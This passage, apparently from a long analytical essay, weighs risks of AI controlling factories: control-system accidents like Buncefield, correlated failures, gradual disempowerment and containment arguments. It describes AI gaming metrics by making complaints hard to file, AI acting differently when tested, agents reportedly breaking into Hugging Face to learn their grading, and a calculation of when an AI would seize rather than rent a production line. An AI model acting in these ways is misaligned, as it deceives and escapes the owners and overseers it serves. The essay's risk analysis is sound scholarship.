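2. It gives a command that creates a hazard.
3. It gives a safe command too early, too late or in the wrong order.
4. It stops a command too soon or continues it for too long.

None of these requires a broken part. In 1999, NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander during its descent. Investigators concluded that the software had most likely treated a false signal from the unfolding landing legs as touchdown and shut off the engines about 40 metres above the surface. The legs and the software probably both worked as specified, but nobody had accounted for how they would interact.

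The nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 involved a similar mismatch, with people as the controllers. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, while a light on the control panel indicated that it was closed. The light showed only that the valve had received the command to close. The reactor had too little water, but the operators believed it had too much and reduced the emergency supply.

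Leveson concluded that making every component more reliable does not make a system safe. In the method she developed, System-Theoretic Process Analysis, engineers start from the losses they want to prevent, work out which commands could contribute to them and in what circumstances, and then look for reasons a controller might give those commands. Chin recommends it for risks that come from feedback and interactions rather than from a simple chain of events.

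### A tank with a stuck gauge

A tank is the simplest case of a controller with a false picture. Suppose a 100 m³ tank holds 50 m³ of liquid. It fills at 2 m³ a minute and drains at 1, so it gains 1 m³ a minute. Its gauge has stuck at 50. The controller has instructions to stop filling when the tank is nearly full, and since the gauge never reads more than half full, it never stops. After t minutes the tank really holds

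V = 50 + (2 − 1) × t

cubic metres, and it overflows after 50 minutes. A separate switch that stops the inflow at 90 m³ would act after 40 minutes, leaving a margin of 10 minutes. The switch knows nothing about the gauge or the controller's plans, and it works for that reason.

The margin would be smaller if an AI had authority over the inflow and raised it to 3 m³ a minute to save time. The tank would then gain 2 m³ a minute, reach the switch after 20 minutes and overflow after 25. The gauge would still read 50, so the screen would not show that the tank was filling faster.

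An AI could also do better than a simple controller here. Flow meters would show that 20 m³ had entered in the first 10 minutes and 10 m³ had left, so the tank should hold 60 m³ and the gauge must be wrong. If the gauge is normally accurate to within 2 m³, the discrepancy would be clear after about 3 minutes. An AI that reads every instrument can make this comparison continuously, but a tired operator on a night shift may not. The AI still has to treat the discrepancy as a reason to stop. If it explains the discrepancy away, for instance by assuming that a flow meter is faulty, it will keep filling the tank.

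### What happened at Buncefield

Something very close to this happened in December 2005 at the Buncefield fuel depot, north of London. *Buncefield: Why did it happen?* (2011), a report by British safety and environmental regulators, sets out the causes. On the evening of 10 December, a large tank began filling with petrol from a pipeline. Shortly after 3 a.m. its gauge stuck, and the displayed level stayed flat while petrol kept arriving. The high-level alarms relied on the same gauge, so they did not sound. A separate high-level switch should have stopped the flow, but it was inoperable because the people who installed and maintained it had not understood how it worked.

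The petrol started to spill at about 5:37 and formed a cloud of vapour, which exploded at 6:01. The explosion and fire injured 43 people and destroyed much of the depot. Nobody died, partly because it was early on a Sunday. The cost came to nearly £1 billion, which in dollars is more than the $1.4 billion at which Stix and colleagues begin to count loss of control. The metal-parts plant could hardly cause that much damage.

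Unlike the tank in the example, which had one fault and a working switch, Buncefield had two faults that nobody had dealt with. The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August. The regulators also said that the site was busier than its designers had planned for, and that supervisors had little control over when or how fast fuel arrived from two of the three pipelines. The tank overflowed about two and a half hours after the gauge stuck, which was long enough for someone to notice if anyone had had the time and information to compare the flow with the level.

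No AI was involved at Buncefield, and a good one might have caught the fault. The accident is evidence that false information and ordinary control of a tank are enough to cause a very large accident. It provides little evidence about whether an AI would make such accidents more or less common.

### Perrow's normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow was more pessimistic than Leveson about preventing accidents. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), which he began after Three Mile Island, he classified systems by two properties. In a complex system, parts interact in ways that designers and operators don't foresee. In a tightly coupled system, steps follow each other so quickly and with so little slack that a fault spreads before anyone can intervene. Perrow argued that a system with both properties will eventually have a serious accident, whatever its operators do, because small failures will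 combine in ways nobody planned for. He called such accidents normal because they are inherent in the system, not because they happen often.

Perrow put nuclear plants and chemical plants in this dangerous category, but he classed most manufacturing, which would include the metal-parts plant, as simple and loosely coupled. If the furnace fails, brackets pile up in front of it, the car maker uses its two days' stock of shafts, and an engineer has time to decide what to do. An AI could move the plant out of the simple and loosely coupled category without causing an accident itself. Spare stock costs money, and an AI instructed to reduce costs might cut the two days to two hours. Chin gives the example of a highly optimised global supply chain, in which a minor disruption sets off feedback that makes the whole system fail.

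Perrow thought that adding safety devices doesn't always help, because each device is another part that can interact with the rest. His critics replied that some organisations run complex, tightly coupled systems for years with very few accidents. Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts at Berkeley studied air traffic control and aircraft carriers, and attributed their low accident rates to constant training, spare capacity and a habit of letting junior staff stop an operation.

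Buncefield fits Leveson's account much better than Perrow's. The interaction between the gauge and the switch was easy to understand, and maintenance would have prevented the explosion. Perrow's theory is more useful as a warning that optimisation reduces slack than as a prediction that a particular plant must fail.

### What a general-purpose AI changes

Industrial plants have had faulty gauges and badly chosen targets for as long as they have had automatic control. A general-purpose AI changes the argument in two ways.

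A general-purpose AI can take a wider range of actions than a simple controller. Engineers can apply Leveson's list to a fuel valve because the valve has few enough commands to check one by one, but nobody can check every action open to an AI with an email account, a budget and access to the production schedule. If the AI wrongly concludes that a tank is half empty, it may keep the inflow open, order more liquid, cancel the tanker that was due to take some away, and tell the night shift that all is well. A reliable shutoff switch would still prevent an overflow, but no similar device would stop the AI from wasting the budget or misinforming the night shift. The coding AI that deleted a production database made a mistake that a simple controller could not have made.

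The other difference is that every copy of an AI has the same faults. Suppose that each of 100 plants has a 1% chance a year of a serious accident due to its control software. If each plant has different software with independent faults, there will be about one accident a year, and the chance of ten or more in the same year is less than one in ten million. Now suppose that all 100 plants run the same AI, and that each year there is a 1% chance that some event, such as a faulty update, triggers a flaw in all of them. On average, 99 years out of 100 will have no accidents and the other will have 100. The average number of accidents a year is the same, but an emergency service equipped for one accident at a time cannot cope with 100.

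Real plants would fall between these extremes, because their equipment differs and their managers would give the AI different instructions. Shared software has already failed in this way. In July 2024, the security firm CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines and hospitals in many countries. CrowdStrike withdrew the update in less than 90 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand. An advantage of using copies is that developers who find a fault can correct it in all of them.

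### Whether accidents correct themselves

People learn from accidents, which is the main reason to doubt that mistakes alone could do permanent damage. A firm that ruins a week's worth of shafts usually checks the next week's more carefully. After Buncefield, the official investigators called for overfill protection that works independently of the gauge, the industry adopted new standards, and courts fined five companies in 2010.

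However, operators do not always learn from accidents at other sites. In October 2009, staff at a depot in Puerto Rico again lacked a reliable reading of the level in a petrol tank, which overflowed, and the vapour exploded. Learning from an accident also requires that someone can identify its cause and that whoever pays for the fix has a reason to do so. Finding out why an AI chose a particular setting is much harder than reading a valve's maintenance record.

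A fault shared by many plants could do its damage before anyone had learned from it. Even then, people could still switch the software off and rebuild, unless the damage also destroyed their ability to do that. The accident view is convincing that harm would be frequent and could be very large. Concluding that accidents could cause a catastrophe without recovery requires further assumptions, such as that several systems needed for recovery would fail at once.

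Chin uses the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 to show how a slow change can make a sudden disaster possible. One very large sell order set off further selling by high-frequency trading algorithms. In less than half an hour, US share indices lost almost $1 trillion in value and recovered most of it. No single algorithm caused the crash, and the market had taken years to become dependent on algorithms. Chin acknowledges that nobody died or lost their autonomy. The crash is a weak precedent for losing control of an economy, because prices recovered and regulators added new limits on sudden price movements. But while traders were handing the market over to software, nothing happened that looked like an accident, so nobody had a reason to correct anything. Writers on gradual handover expect the same to happen across the whole economy.

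### Christiano on what people can measure

Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, described one form of gradual handover in the first half of his 2019 post *What failure looks like*. This form does not require AI systems that seek influence. Those systems are the subject of the second half, which belongs with the arguments of Omohundro and Bostrom.

Christiano started from the fact that it is easier to train a machine to improve a number than to achieve what the number stands for. For example, one can reduce reported crime without preventing crime, or raise an investor's wealth on paper without giving him more real control over anything. In his scenario, as AI becomes more capable, people get much better at whatever they can measure and only slightly better at the rest. At first the results are good, because the measures still follow what people care about. Firms earn more profit and,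 on the whole, make better products.

Later, improving the measures stops serving the goals. In the metal-parts plant, an AI that has to reduce complaints might first improve the shafts. Once the easy improvements are used up, it may be easier to make complaining difficult than to improve the shafts further. The owner sees complaints fall in either case. Christiano expected the same problem to affect the people whose job is to notice it. Regulators, auditors and investors would rely on AI that improves their own measures, so their reports would look good too. Anyone who still understood the problem would then be trying to change a world full of systems that are very good at keeping their measures looking good.

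This is specification gaming on the scale of a society. In the boat race, the trainers could watch the screen and see that the boat was burning. Christiano's argument depends on people having no comparable way to see the failure, or no longer being able to interpret what they see. The car maker whose shafts crack can see the failure, at least for a while.

### Critch's production web

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, made factories central to the story. His 2021 post *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* describes a "production web" of automated companies, which forms in roughly these steps:

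1. Software firms sell an assistant that reads a company's accounts, messages and workflows and recommends more profitable decisions.
2. Managers discover that the assistant can do most of their work and let it direct their staff.
3. Companies that keep human managers fall behind, so nearly all companies automate.
4. The most automated companies, in sectors such as materials, construction, utilities and manufacturing, trade increasingly with one another.
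5. Together, they become able to supply everything they need without help from anyone else.
6. People realise that the companies' aims are incompatible with their own long-term survival, but they depend on the companies too much to stop them. Production eventually uses up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water.

Competition explains why each step follows from the last. Suppose several firms make a shaft for $100 and sell it for $104. One of them gives an AI control of buying and scheduling, and its cost falls to $94. It sells at $98, still earns $4 a shaft, and takes its rivals' customers. The others would lose $2 a shaft at that price, so they either give an AI the same control or close. Once all the remaining firms use AI this way, competition brings the price down to about $95.

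The firms now earn $1 a shaft instead of $4. The car maker benefits from cheaper shafts, but none of the firms can go back to human managers. A firm that did would have costs of $100 a shaft and lose $5 on each one. Its owner has full legal authority to dismiss the AI, but doing so would bankrupt him.

Critch called such a process robust and agent-agnostic, meaning that it reaches much the same result whichever firms or AIs take part. If one company withdraws on principle, a competitor takes its place, so correcting one AI changes very little. Grey and Segerie make the same point about what they call systemic risks, which can arise without any single AI behaving badly. Responsibility for these risks is spread across many firms and institutions.

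In the discussion of Critch's post, Christiano doubted that the story works if each AI really does what its owners want. He argued that shareholders don't want to run out of drinking water, so an AI that served them faithfully would warn them and help them agree on a limit. Critch thought that faithful AIs could still produce a bad outcome for their owners as a group, as faithful human managers do when an industry pollutes a river. The history of river pollution partly supports Critch's view. Managers who did exactly what their shareholders wanted have polluted many rivers, though governments have also cleaned many of them up.

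The first three steps need little more than the ordinary economics of automation. The fifth is a much larger claim, because it requires a set of companies that can mine, build, repair and generate power without any people. No such set of companies exists, and whether one could exist depends on machinery and supply rather than competition. Without the fifth step, the companies would still need human work, and people could still refuse to do it.

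### Gradual disempowerment

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues extended the argument beyond companies in their 2025 paper *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argued that economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people control them deliberately, by voting, buying and owning. These systems also need people's cooperation, which they lose if they neglect people too badly. A factory needs workers, a government needs taxpayers and soldiers, and a film needs an audience and a crew.

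AI could weaken that dependence step by step. When it does a job more cheaply than a person, firms hire fewer people and pay less in wages. People then have less to spend, and a factory that follows demand makes less for them and more for other firms. Suppose $70 of every $100 in the metal-parts plant's orders traces to people buying cars, and $30 to companies building plants and data centres. If those figures were reversed, then simply by serving its customers well, the AI running the line would give priority to the companies.

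Governments could also do less for their citizens, because a state that collects its taxes from automated companies has less reason to keep people healthy, educated and content. Political scientists have long described a similar pattern in countries that depend on oil revenue. If AI also runs the administration and the security forces, officials and soldiers can no longer refuse an order. In culture, AI could write much of what people read and provide some of their companionship.

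Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that these changes would reinforce one another. Today, people can vote to restrain companies when markets treat them badly, and can organise against a government that ignores them. But companies that no longer need workers can use their wealth to influence the government, and AI-written media can shape what voters ask for. A society might therefore lose several of these checks at about the same time.

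The metal-parts plant needs workers, so a walkout would limit what a misaligned AI could do there, and the owners and the government have a reason to listen to the workers. Replacing them with robots would remove both protections, even if the plant's AI behaved perfectly.

### How experts rate the loss of human agency

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts about 24 risks from AI, including "loss of human agency and autonomy". The study used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings, read one another's reasons and may then revise their ratings, and ran three rounds between September and November 2025. For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the following five years. The highest level, catastrophe, meant harm such as more than a million deaths or more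 than $100 billion in losses.

Experts gave loss of human agency, like all the other risks, at least a 5% chance of catastrophe even if companies and governments made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. It was not among the five risks that experts gave more than a 10% chance under those conditions, nor among the five with the highest average severity.

Several of the processes behind a gradual handover ranked higher. Experts put the chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics, meaning a race that leads to the release of unsafe systems, at 16.6% if current practices continued and 7% with pragmatic efforts. For the concentration of power and wealth through AI, the figures were 18% and 11%. In their written reasons, the experts mentioned self-reinforcing advantages, such as access to computing power and political influence. The manufacturing category, which also covers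 farming, mining and construction, got fairly low vulnerability ratings, which Saeri and colleagues connect with its limited use of AI.

These ratings are a poor test of the gradual view. The survey asked about the period up to 2030, while Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues describe a process that could take much longer. Saeri and colleagues note that experts may find it easier to picture a security catastrophe than one caused by slow social change. Their definition of the risk also covers people who feel disempowered or become mentally dependent on AI, so the experts were not all rating the same thing. One was thinking mainly of people who use chatbots as therapists. Another gave a 10% chance of catastrophe under current practices and cited gradual disempowerment. A third expected millions of AI agents to become so essential that nobody could simply turn them off.

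The percentages could also be too high. Experts rated a risk's severity only if they claimed expertise on it, and 127 of the 272 claimed expertise on loss of human agency. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists may be unusually worried about their own subject, and that experts tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than the best forecasters do.

### Whether formal authority is enough

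Owners, voters and courts would keep their legal powers throughout a gradual handover. Shareholders could still replace the board, and a parliament could still tax automated companies or break them up. As Sienicki and Sienicki point out about delegation, people who can revise an arrangement haven't permanently lost control of it.

Governments have used such powers on a very large scale. In February 1942, the United States stopped civilian car production, and within months car makers were making tanks and aircraft engines. No AI company today is anywhere near independent enough to ignore such an order. But the 1942 order worked because thousands of managers, engineers and machinists knew how to carry it out. A government giving the same order to a fully automated industry would depend on the industry's AI for both the work and information about what was possible.

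If the AI obeys, the conversion might go faster than it did in 1942, and the objection succeeds. So the gradual view needs a further condition, one that doesn't follow merely from firms having delegated a lot of decisions. The AI might distort what the government sees, as in Christiano's account. Governments might not dare to give the order while their rivals keep producing, as Critch's account would suggest. Or the people who would benefit from the order might no longer have enough influence to get it issued, as Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues fear. All three are possible, and ordinary politics offers milder versions of each.

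Formal authority is weakest where a single owner acts alone, as the price example shows. A legislature could solve the problem within its borders by requiring every shaft maker to keep human managers, but shafts would become more expensive, and the legislature would then have to deal with imports.

### How the remedies differ

Most remedies for accidents apply to particular plants and systems. Engineers can fit a separate switch, compare the gauge with the flow meters and give the AI only the permissions its task needs. Firms can test an objective before relying on it, keep some spare stock, and avoid running the same AI everywhere. Many of these measures pay for themselves, because the owner of a wrecked furnace bears much of the cost. Regulation is still necessary where neighbours would bear the cost, as they did at Buncefield.

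A gradual handover can't be fixed by replacing a faulty part. Chin observes that the danger is hard to reduce at its source, which is capable AI, because people want capable AI. He focuses instead on how society introduces AI and whether people's economic needs are met. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the Delphi study, similarly suggests that guardrails on AI models may not be enough for structural problems, which may also need competition policy, labour protections and changes in governance. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues want researchers to measure how much influence people still have over economies and governments, so that people can notice a decline before it becomes hard to reverse.

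Such measures have to bind competitors as well as the firm that adopts them. Saeri and colleagues describe the same difficulty among AI developers, where a company that slows down for safety bears the disadvantage alone, though everyone benefits.

The remedies can also work against each other. A firm that makes its AI more reliable has fewer accidents, which gives it more reason to let the AI make further decisions. If an excellent AI had controlled Buncefield's tanks, the depot might never have exploded, and its owners might have dispensed with the supervisors. A rule that plants must keep enough trained staff to run the line by hand would help with both mistakes and gradual handover, because those people could take over when the AI failed and would keep some influence the rest of the time. But trained staff cost money every year, including years without an accident, and a shaft maker earning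 $1 a shaft will not pay for them unless its competitors have to as well.

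## The view that the danger can be contained

*AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by the Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is the best-known statement of the view that people can contain the danger. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to follow much the same pattern as earlier industries, which often accepted expensive safeguards once a government required them of every competitor. Steamboats, mines and meatpacking plants used to be dangerous partly because a careless firm could undercut a careful one, and regulation removed most of that advantage.

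"AI as Normal Technology" calls AI normal in the sense that it can remain a tool under the control of people and organisations without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. The paper also counts electricity and the internet as normal technologies, and it predicts that AI will transform the economy too, though over decades.

### Capability and power

In Bostrom's story, a sufficiently intelligent AI can get whatever else it needs. Narayanan and Kapoor think the word "intelligence" obscures a step in this argument. An AI's capability is what it can do given a task and the means to carry it out. They write that "what is at stake is power—the ability to modify one's environment". People today are biologically similar to their distant ancestors, but better knowledge and tools let them change the planet's climate.

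On this view, disaster happens in two steps. More capable AI gains more power, and then people lose control of it. Those who fear misaligned AI mostly doubt that anyone can prevent the first step, so they try to make sure that a powerful AI will have the right objectives. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop capable AI from acquiring that much power.

Suppose the metal-parts firm runs two copies of the same AI, one advising the shift supervisor and the other running the line. Both are equally capable, but only the second can ruin a week's output of shafts without anyone's approval, because the firm chose to give it control of the line.

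In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) recalls a conversation in which he defined intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains. The other person asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Presidents can do a great deal mainly because other people carry out their orders.

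The example is less reassuring than it looks, because if power comes mostly from what others grant, an AI doesn't have to be brilliant to have a lot of it. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that a system with narrow abilities can still create serious risks if enough organisations use it or it influences important decisions. The distinction between capability and power weakens the story of a superintelligence that out-plans everyone, but it supports the claim that granted control can be dangerous in itself, so containment depends on how carefully people grant that control.

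### How quickly firms hand over dangerous work

Narayanan and Kapoor think that firms and public bodies are careful where mistakes are costly. They compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment. Most used simple, decades-old statistical techniques. Self-driving cars took more than twenty years to develop because developers could not let them learn from crashes as a chess program learns from lost games.

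For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity did little for productivity in factories. Owners gained much only when they rearranged them around production lines, which also meant changing how they hired, trained and supervised workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to require similar reorganisation.

They apply this to the paperclip story. They argue that an AI will have to perform reliably where less is at stake before it is allowed to make important decisions. They imagine a robot whose owner asks it to fetch paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. If it takes the instruction literally, it may break traffic laws or steal the paperclips, and its owner will switch it off and have it redesigned. Nobody would put it in charge of a factory. Similarly, an AI that turned shaft steel into unwanted brackets during a month's trial would never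 be given control of the company accounts.

A trial is useful only if it resembles the later job. One of Narayanan and Kapoor's own examples shows what happens otherwise. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that had seemed accurate in internal tests. In use, it missed two thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which is no help in predicting a disease the doctor has already begun to treat. Likewise, a year of good decisions about furnace temperature is little evidence that an AI would handle a bank account well.

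An AI might also behave well in a trial because it recognizes that it is being tested. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that researchers have seen some deception in leading models, but they call it a "mere engineering problem". Developers can examine a model's internals and use other AI to look for deception, and banks, auditors and safety regulators provide further checks outside the model. Whether these checks are enough depends on how AI systems actually behave, which the example of the paperclip robot can't establish.

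### Granting authority because it pays

The best reply to the argument from slow adoption is that firms may give AI authority because it is profitable. In the price example, a shaft maker that kept human managers lost $5 on every shaft. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves call letting AI do larger tasks from end to end an "ever-present temptation". They expect the resulting errors to discourage firms from doing this, since badly controlled AI makes poor business sense, and they want regulation to discourage it further.

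Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence comes from self-driving cars. Waymo had a reputation for caution and became the market leader. Cruise was more aggressive and lost its licence, and Uber, whose safety culture was notoriously lax, had to sell its self-driving unit. They also give social media as a counterexample. Companies there competed to build ever more compelling feeds, and neither customers nor regulators did much to stop them, partly because it is hard to prove that a feed caused a particular harm.

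Harm from an AI-run plant could resemble either case. If the AI wrecks a furnace, everyone can see it, as with a car crash. If it gradually makes customers dependent on the plant, or the owner dependent on the AI, the harm is more like that of social media. The expected check also works only on AI that makes mistakes, because a firm has no reason to stop delegating to reliable AI, which is the kind the gradual view is about.

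Slow adoption may only postpone the problem. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, interprets Narayanan as expecting that AI will eventually make most of the decisions made by someone like Tim Cook, the longtime head of Apple, though its writer worries about having misunderstood him. If this reading is right, the two sides agree about much of the delegation but disagree about how long it will take and whether people will still be in charge afterwards.

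The argument also applies only to work that people recognise as dangerous, and firms don't usually think of buying steel or paying contractors as dangerous. The metal-parts firm might give an AI a company credit card in the first month but spend ten years deciding whether to let it control the furnace.

### What changed in 2026

In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor restated their position in AI as Normal Technology, the newsletter they had renamed after the essay. They wrote that many limits on the power of AI systems "are (and should be) external to those systems", so an AI could not remove them by improving its own design. They argued that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI rather than when they develop it. They thought that people could control AI without solving the problem of its objectives, and that doing so "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

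In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents reached the internet during an evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how they were being graded. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, published that September, Kapoor and Narayanan agreed with security experts that OpenAI had not taken adequate precautions, and wrote that known methods would have prevented the break-in. But they also said that controlling AI agents "is not a solved problem", and called for research into better methods, practical tools based on existing ones, and organisational changes so that companies use them. They are now cautiously optimistic, provided that companies and governments make these investments. They also want AI companies to be liable for what their agents do.

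That is a real change from "doesn't even seem particularly hard", though they still think that correcting an AI's objectives would not be enough by itself. The incident also shows a weakness in the claim that risks arise at deployment, because the agents were still under evaluation and no cautious customer had had a chance to try them on something unimportant first. It is much weaker evidence about factories, since the agents broke into a computer system and did not acquire or run any industrial equipment.

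### Materials, time and cooperation

To achieve much in the physical world, even an AI that escapes its limits needs, besides intelligence, steel, electricity, machines, time to run experiments, and usually people willing to help. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that some knowledge comes only from trying things on people or organisations, as with new drugs and economic policies, and that society limits how fast anyone may run such trials. Much of what a firm's staff know also isn't written down, so an AI can't learn it by reading.

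Suppose a shaft maker is developing a new product. Each design takes engineers 10 days, testing it under load takes another 10, and the fifth design is the first to pass, so the project takes 100 days. An AI that produces each design instantly, but is no better at it than the engineers, reduces this to 50 days. If the AI also gets the design right the first time, the project takes 10 days. Better judgement therefore saves a lot of time by avoiding failed tests, but the project still takes at least 10 days unless the AI finds a trustworthy substitute for the test.

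People who worry about giving an AI control of a plant can accept that intelligence may not replace materials and labour, because that control supplies both. The AI running the line already has the steel, the machines and the test equipment, and the workers already follow its schedule. They don't have to share its objective or even know what it is.

The reply holds for the plant itself. An AI that controls a furnace and some cutting machines can use them for anything they can do, and it can buy a limited amount more with its budget. But this does not give it control of a power station or a chip factory. To get those it would have to expand, and the constraints of materials and construction time would then apply again at a larger scale. How tight those constraints are depends on the physical limits of industrial growth.

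### Trading instead of seizing

A critic of the power-seeking argument suggested in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum that an AI with unusual aims might do better to obtain the resources it wants lawfully. Most people get food, houses and money by working and trading rather than by theft, even though they don't all share the same values. If they did, criminal law would hardly be necessary. In the critic's view, the law is a compromise that lets people with conflicting aims pursue them without constantly fighting, and it could do the same for AI. An AI's greater intelligence would not necessarily break this arrangement, because more intelligent AI could also help courts and police enforce the law.

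In the earlier calculation, the AI needed a 60% chance of success for seizing a second production line to be worthwhile over 30 days. That calculation left out the option of renting the line. Suppose the AI can rent it from the first day for 40 of the 100 units that each line makes daily. Over 30 days, it keeps 4,800 units from the two lines at no risk. A successful seizure yields 5,000, so the AI would now need a 96% chance of success. Over 300 days, the option to rent raises the threshold from about 51% to about 81%.

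The rental terms matter a great deal. If the owner of the second line distrusts the AI and demands 90 units a day, renting brings in only 3,300 units over 30 days, and the threshold falls back to 66%. Refusing to offer an AI reasonable terms could therefore make seizure more attractive. If nobody could stop the AI, it would gain more over either period by seizing the line than by renting it.

The main reply to the argument about trade is that trade is attractive only while the other side can enforce the terms. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay on historical analogies for AI, argues that once AI surpasses people in planning, persuasion and coordination, human preferences will stop mattering because people will no longer have the power to enforce them. The English East India Company's dealings with the Mughal empire changed in a similar way. In the 1680s the Company fought the empire,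 lost, and had to pay a fine to get its trading rights back. By 1765 it had defeated a much weaker emperor and obtained the right to collect the taxes of Bengal.

A second difficulty is that an AI at the metal-parts firm has no money of its own. If it rents another production line to pursue an aim the owners don't share, the landlord gets a fair deal but the owners pay for it. An employee who did this would be guilty of fraud. The argument from trade applies much better to an AI with its own earnings and legal standing than to one acting on somebody else's authority.

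An AI could also gain a great deal of power through lawful trade. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales treats whether AI would acquire power and whether people would lose theirs as separate questions. A rich AI that obeyed the law and paid its taxes might be no worse than a rich company. But Critch's production web, whose companies also trade with one another, would be much worse.

### Whether weapons matter more

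The East India Company needed an army to defeat the emperor, which suggests another objection. Some people accept that AI could be very dangerous but think attention should go to weapons and pathogens, not factories. They argue mainly that weapons do harm faster. A nuclear weapon can destroy a city in a day, whereas economic changes take months or years, leaving time to notice them. They add that money is harmless until somebody spends it, and that banks and governments can watch for suspicious spending and block it.

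Slow adoption of AI offers little protection against weapons. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan concede that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. Their original essay leaves out military AI, so their optimism there doesn't extend to AI that controls weapons.

But weapons are made in factories. *Stuxnet, not Skynet* (2023), a speculative essay, argues that a hostile superhuman AI could defeat humanity with fairly ordinary weapons, and that the hard part would be automating the economy first. Until then, the AI would depend on human workers and could not risk losing them. In the essay's scenario, people help automate the economy because it is profitable, and by the time the AI needs weapons, it already runs the factories that make them.

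One commenter on the essay thinks this concedes the case for containment, because the AI never reaches the last step if people keep control of the dangerous equipment, such as weapons and the plants that could produce them. That seems right for obviously dangerous equipment, but it is harder to apply to an ordinary machine shop, which could make parts for a tractor or a weapon.

An attack with a pathogen similarly depends on the physical world. Kapoor and Narayanan note that AI may make information easier to get, but that an attack also requires materials, specialised equipment and practical skill. They recommend defences at those later stages, such as better screening of orders for synthetic biology. This screening would work the same way whether a person or an AI with a purchasing account placed the order.

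Defenders of the broader concern add that access to weapons matters mainly for an AI that people can still stop. If nobody can stop it, it can obtain weapons later, so withholding weapons at first only delays the outcome. This may well be true of a superintelligence. With a less capable AI, the delay could save people by giving them time to find the fault and cut off funding.

Weapons probably deserve priority if the aim is to prevent sudden mass deaths, but that does not show that factories should be ignored. The Buncefield explosion involved no weapon, and neither would a gradual handover of control. The two concerns also compete for resources less than they might seem to, because the engineers who fit shutoff switches are not the people who screen orders for dangerous biological material.

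### Facts and caution

Evidence could in principle settle most of these disagreements. The rest would remain, because people differ over how much to spend, or give up, to avoid a risk that may not exist.

| Disagreement | Mostly about | What could help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether firms wait for good evidence before giving AI authority | Facts | Records of what firms let AI do, including spending |
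| How far intelligence can replace materials and experiments | Facts | Development and construction times in automated industry |
| Whether an AI with unusual aims would trade or seize | Facts | Tests of AI agents that have both options |
| Whether weapons should come before factories | Both | Better estimates of each danger, and a view on rare disasters |
| Whether to restrict AI before it has done great harm | Caution | No experiment, though evidence would narrow the dispute |

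Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could show whether it is. They compare it with the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Further measurements resolved the uncertainty. The comparison is helpful but imperfect, because astronomers could measure the asteroid without affecting its course, whereas people learn how AI uses authority partly by giving it some.

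People rarely argue about cheap precautions. A separate shutoff switch that costs $100,000 is worth buying if it reduces the chance of a $1 billion accident by more than 1 in 10,000, even for people who don't believe in misaligned AI. People disagree about expensive measures, such as preventing companies from releasing powerful models. Kapoor and Narayanan think that a restriction needs a stronger justification if it comes before any demonstrated harm, burdens people who aren't responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They prefer resilience, meaning the ability to withstand damage and recover from it.

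Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* makes a similar argument. Its two authors, who claim no expertise in AI but have long criticised predictions of environmental catastrophe, recommend examining how a disaster could actually happen. They expect the new risks to closely resemble old ones, with remedies "much closer at hand" than either side supposes. They do not think AI is safe, however, and say that software can do terrible damage without being autonomous.

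Narayanan and Kapoor fear that strict limits on who may build AI would leave it under the control of a few companies. More plants would then share the same AI and its flaws. They admit that their preference for making AI widely available would be wrong if an uncontrollable superintelligence were possible. Resilience also has to be built first, and they say that governments, especially the US government, have so far done little about it.

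### The four questions that divide the views

Much of the disagreement about AI in control of factories and other systems comes down to four questions:

1. How much damage can commands to machinery do? All three views assume some, but they differ on whether interlocks and physical limits would keep it local.
2. How do AI systems behave when they have authority? The fear of misaligned AI depends on their pursuing aims that nobody gave them, and the hope of containment depends on trials revealing it if they do.
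3. Does control spread? An AI confined to one plant can cause an accident, but a catastrophe would usually require control of many systems, whether the AI seizes them or people hand them over.
4. Can people limit an AI's authority and withdraw it? Narayanan and Kapoor believe so, given enough investment, while writers on gradual handover fear that withdrawal will become too expensive long before it becomes impossible.

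## How much damage commands to machinery can do

Researchers and hackers have wrecked industrial machines several times by sending commands to the machines' controls. These cases help answer the first of the four questions, how serious the damage can be. People planned all of them, so they aren't evidence of what an AI would do with control of a plant.

### Four cases

In March 2007, engineers at the Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, tested whether commands alone could destroy a large generator. In the test, called Aurora, they connected a 2.25-megawatt diesel generator to the laboratory's grid. They then sent commands through a relay that normally protected the generator, repeatedly disconnecting the machine and reconnecting it at the wrong moments. Each reconnection jolted the machine, which shook, smoked and failed within about three minutes.

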